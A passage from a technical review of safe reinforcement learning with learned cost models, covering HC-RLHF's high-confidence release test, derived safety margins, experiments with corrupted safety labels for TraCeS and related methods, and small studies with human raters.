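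Neither remedy corrects an error in the cost labels. If the cost model assigns 0 to a collision, all four critics learn from that 0, and even the highest estimate will be too low. To catch this error, the designer would need several cost models, at least one of which predicts the danger. Models trained on the same collision-free rides are likely to miss it together, so the chance that they all miss it is probably higher than if their errors were independent. For four independent models that each miss it with probability 0.1, that chance would be 1 in 10,000.

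### Testing the finished policy with a learned cost

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to the approach of Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets. It trains the language model on the first set under a stricter constraint than necessary, in which the average predicted cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below a limit. It then scores the model's responses to the second set and releases the model only if

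$$\bar C+t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\le 0$$

Here $\bar C$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted costs over $m$ responses, and $t$ depends on the required confidence. Otherwise the method returns no model.

Suppose the mean predicted cost is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 1. At 95 per cent confidence, the left-hand side is about 0.002 for 1,000 responses and −0.013 for 2,000, so the same model fails the test with 1,000 responses and passes it with 2,000. Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models in this way and report that HC-RLHF produces safe models with high probability and can improve both harmlessness and helpfulness over earlier methods.

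HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the average predicted cost, which may differ from the true harm. If the cost model doesn't recognise a kind of harmful response and gives it a safe score of −1, testing more responses only increases confidence in the wrong average. The zero point is also doubtful, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set it. Adding 1 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could make a model that passed the safety test fail it.

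Rare harm can also lead the test to pass an unsafe policy, even with true labels. If none of 100 rides contains a collision, the mean and standard deviation are both 0, so the upper limit is 0 and the policy passes. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume that the average follows a bell curve. That version would avoid the false pass, but it would need about 1.5 million collision-free rides to show that the collision rate is at most one in 1,000.

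### How large should a safety margin be?

A designer could also train the policy against a lower threshold. If the model is known to predict only two-thirds of the true cost, a threshold of 0.67 on predicted cost keeps the true cost at about 1. But it is hard to measure how much the model underestimates the cost, especially when training has drawn the policy towards the model's errors. Lowering the threshold also doesn't help with a danger whose predicted cost is 0.

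Shmueli and Shperberg tried to derive such a margin for policies trained in a learned simulator, which in their tests usually predicted too little cost. They split the error into two parts: the cost assigned to the current step, and the prediction of what happens next. For 14 simulated steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the margin is

$$13.1\,\epsilon_c+83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the average error in the cost of a step, $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a step, and $\epsilon_P$ measures the error in predicting the next state on a scale from 0 to 1. On the running robots, they estimated $\epsilon_c$ at no more than 0.004, which adds only about 0.05. But they could not usefully bound $\epsilon_P$ from the recorded data, and any value above 0.16 makes the margin larger than the biggest error possible.

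On one StarCraft map, the model underestimated the total cost by about a third, but errors in the cost of individual steps accounted for less than 1 per cent of the real cost. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from errors in predicting what happens next. This means a cost model can look accurate on recorded steps and still mislead an agent that plans in a simulator.

### Tests with wrong labels

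Gelo and colleagues corrupted the labels on their highway data in two tests. The first moved each stop by up to 15 steps, in multiples of five. The second flipped the labels of a random 20 per cent of trajectories, removing the stop from unsafe ones and adding one at a random moment to safe ones. They kept the cost threshold that had worked best with clean labels. Violation rates rose more sharply for the raw final label and for the classifier than for RCI, while reward stayed stable. They show these results only as charts, with three runs per setting.

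The recorded drivers collided often, which makes the label-flipping test easier than it would be if harm were rare. If 2,500 of 5,000 recorded rides are unsafe, flipping a fifth of the labels leaves 2,000 correct "unsafe" labels and adds 500 false ones. If only five rides are unsafe, it leaves about four correct "unsafe" labels and adds 999 false ones. Even a 1 per cent error rate would produce about 50 false "unsafe" labels, compared with about five correct ones.

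Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with random errors in the labels on partial trajectories, using 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. The table gives mean reward and mean true cost, and the cost limit is 25.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,607 / 15.9 | 2,293 / 24.4 | 2,346 / 17.2 |
| Hopper | 1,426 / 18.0 | 1,344 / 33.9 | 1,373 / 27.3 | 1,310 / 49.0 |
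| AntRun | 494 / 23.0 | 469 / 21.0 | 364 / 18.8 | 310 / 25.8 |
| CarRun | 566 / 21.4 | 544 / 17.8 | 532 / 11.7 | 457 / 27.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate label noise. Their results support this on three of the four tasks, but on Hopper the cost exceeded the limit with only 5 per cent of labels wrong. With 20 per cent wrong, costs exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, though those on Hopper and CarRun varied enormously between runs.

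They expect noise to make the method more cautious, because it widens the gap between the constraint they want and the stricter one they enforce. The effect could be strong. If 20 per cent of labels are wrong, a model that fits them perfectly gives a safe ride a 0.8 probability of being acceptable. The ride's surrogate cost is then $-\ln 0.8\approx 0.22$, more than twice the threshold of 0.105. Even a policy that never broke the limit would appear to fail, so the multiplier would keep rising. This is consistent with the AntRun result, where reward fell by 37 per cent.

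Noise also makes dangerous rides harder to tell from safe ones. The same ideal model gives a violating ride about 58 times the surrogate cost of a safe one when 5 per cent of labels are wrong, but only about seven times when 20 per cent are wrong. This may partly explain why Hopper's true cost rose instead of falling. RLSF's majority rule would be less sensitive to such random errors, but Chirra and colleagues did not test it with noisy labels.

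### What happens with human raters

Low and colleagues also ran a small study with a human annotator. The policy had to keep HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from falling over for 150 steps. They switched off the task reward, so the policy learned only from the safety signal. For each of three training runs per method, the annotator labelled 100 trajectories by whether the robot fell. The annotator then judged ten new trajectories per run without knowing which method had produced them.

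| Method | Trajectories without a fall | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 17.0 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 |
| Separate cost and threshold | 33.3% | 26.2 |

These percentages are 20, 15 and 10 trajectories out of 30. The study shows that TraCeS can learn something useful from 100 human verdicts. It doesn't establish that TraCeS is better than RLSF, since chance could easily explain a difference of five trajectories. One TraCeS trajectory in three still ended in a fall. The study also switched off the reward, and seeking reward is what leads a policy towards dangers the cost model misses, so it can't show whether human labels would be good enough with the reward on.

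A fall is also easy to recognise, whereas raters may disagree about whether a robot passed too close to a pedestrian. Chirra and colleagues ask evaluators to reject a segment if it contains any unsafe step, because they expect less consistent answers if people must count unsafe steps or use their own judgement. They did not test this with people, and neither they nor Low and colleagues measured how often two people agree about the same trajectory. In most other experiments on learned costs, raters can't disagree because a program computes the labels from the simulator's true cost.

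Where researchers do measure agreement, the raw percentage can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two raters each reject ten of 1,000 rides, none of them the same. They agree on 98 per cent of all rides, but on none of the rides that either rejected. A more useful figure is the share of one rater's rejected rides that the other also rejects.

Low and colleagues warn that supervisors may also become stricter during training, in which case old and new labels describe different limits. They tested TraCeS with a true cost limit of 50 instead of 25, and it stayed within the limit on all four tasks. But the limit was constant within each run, so this shows that TraCeS can learn a different standard but doesn't test how well it works when the standard changes during training.
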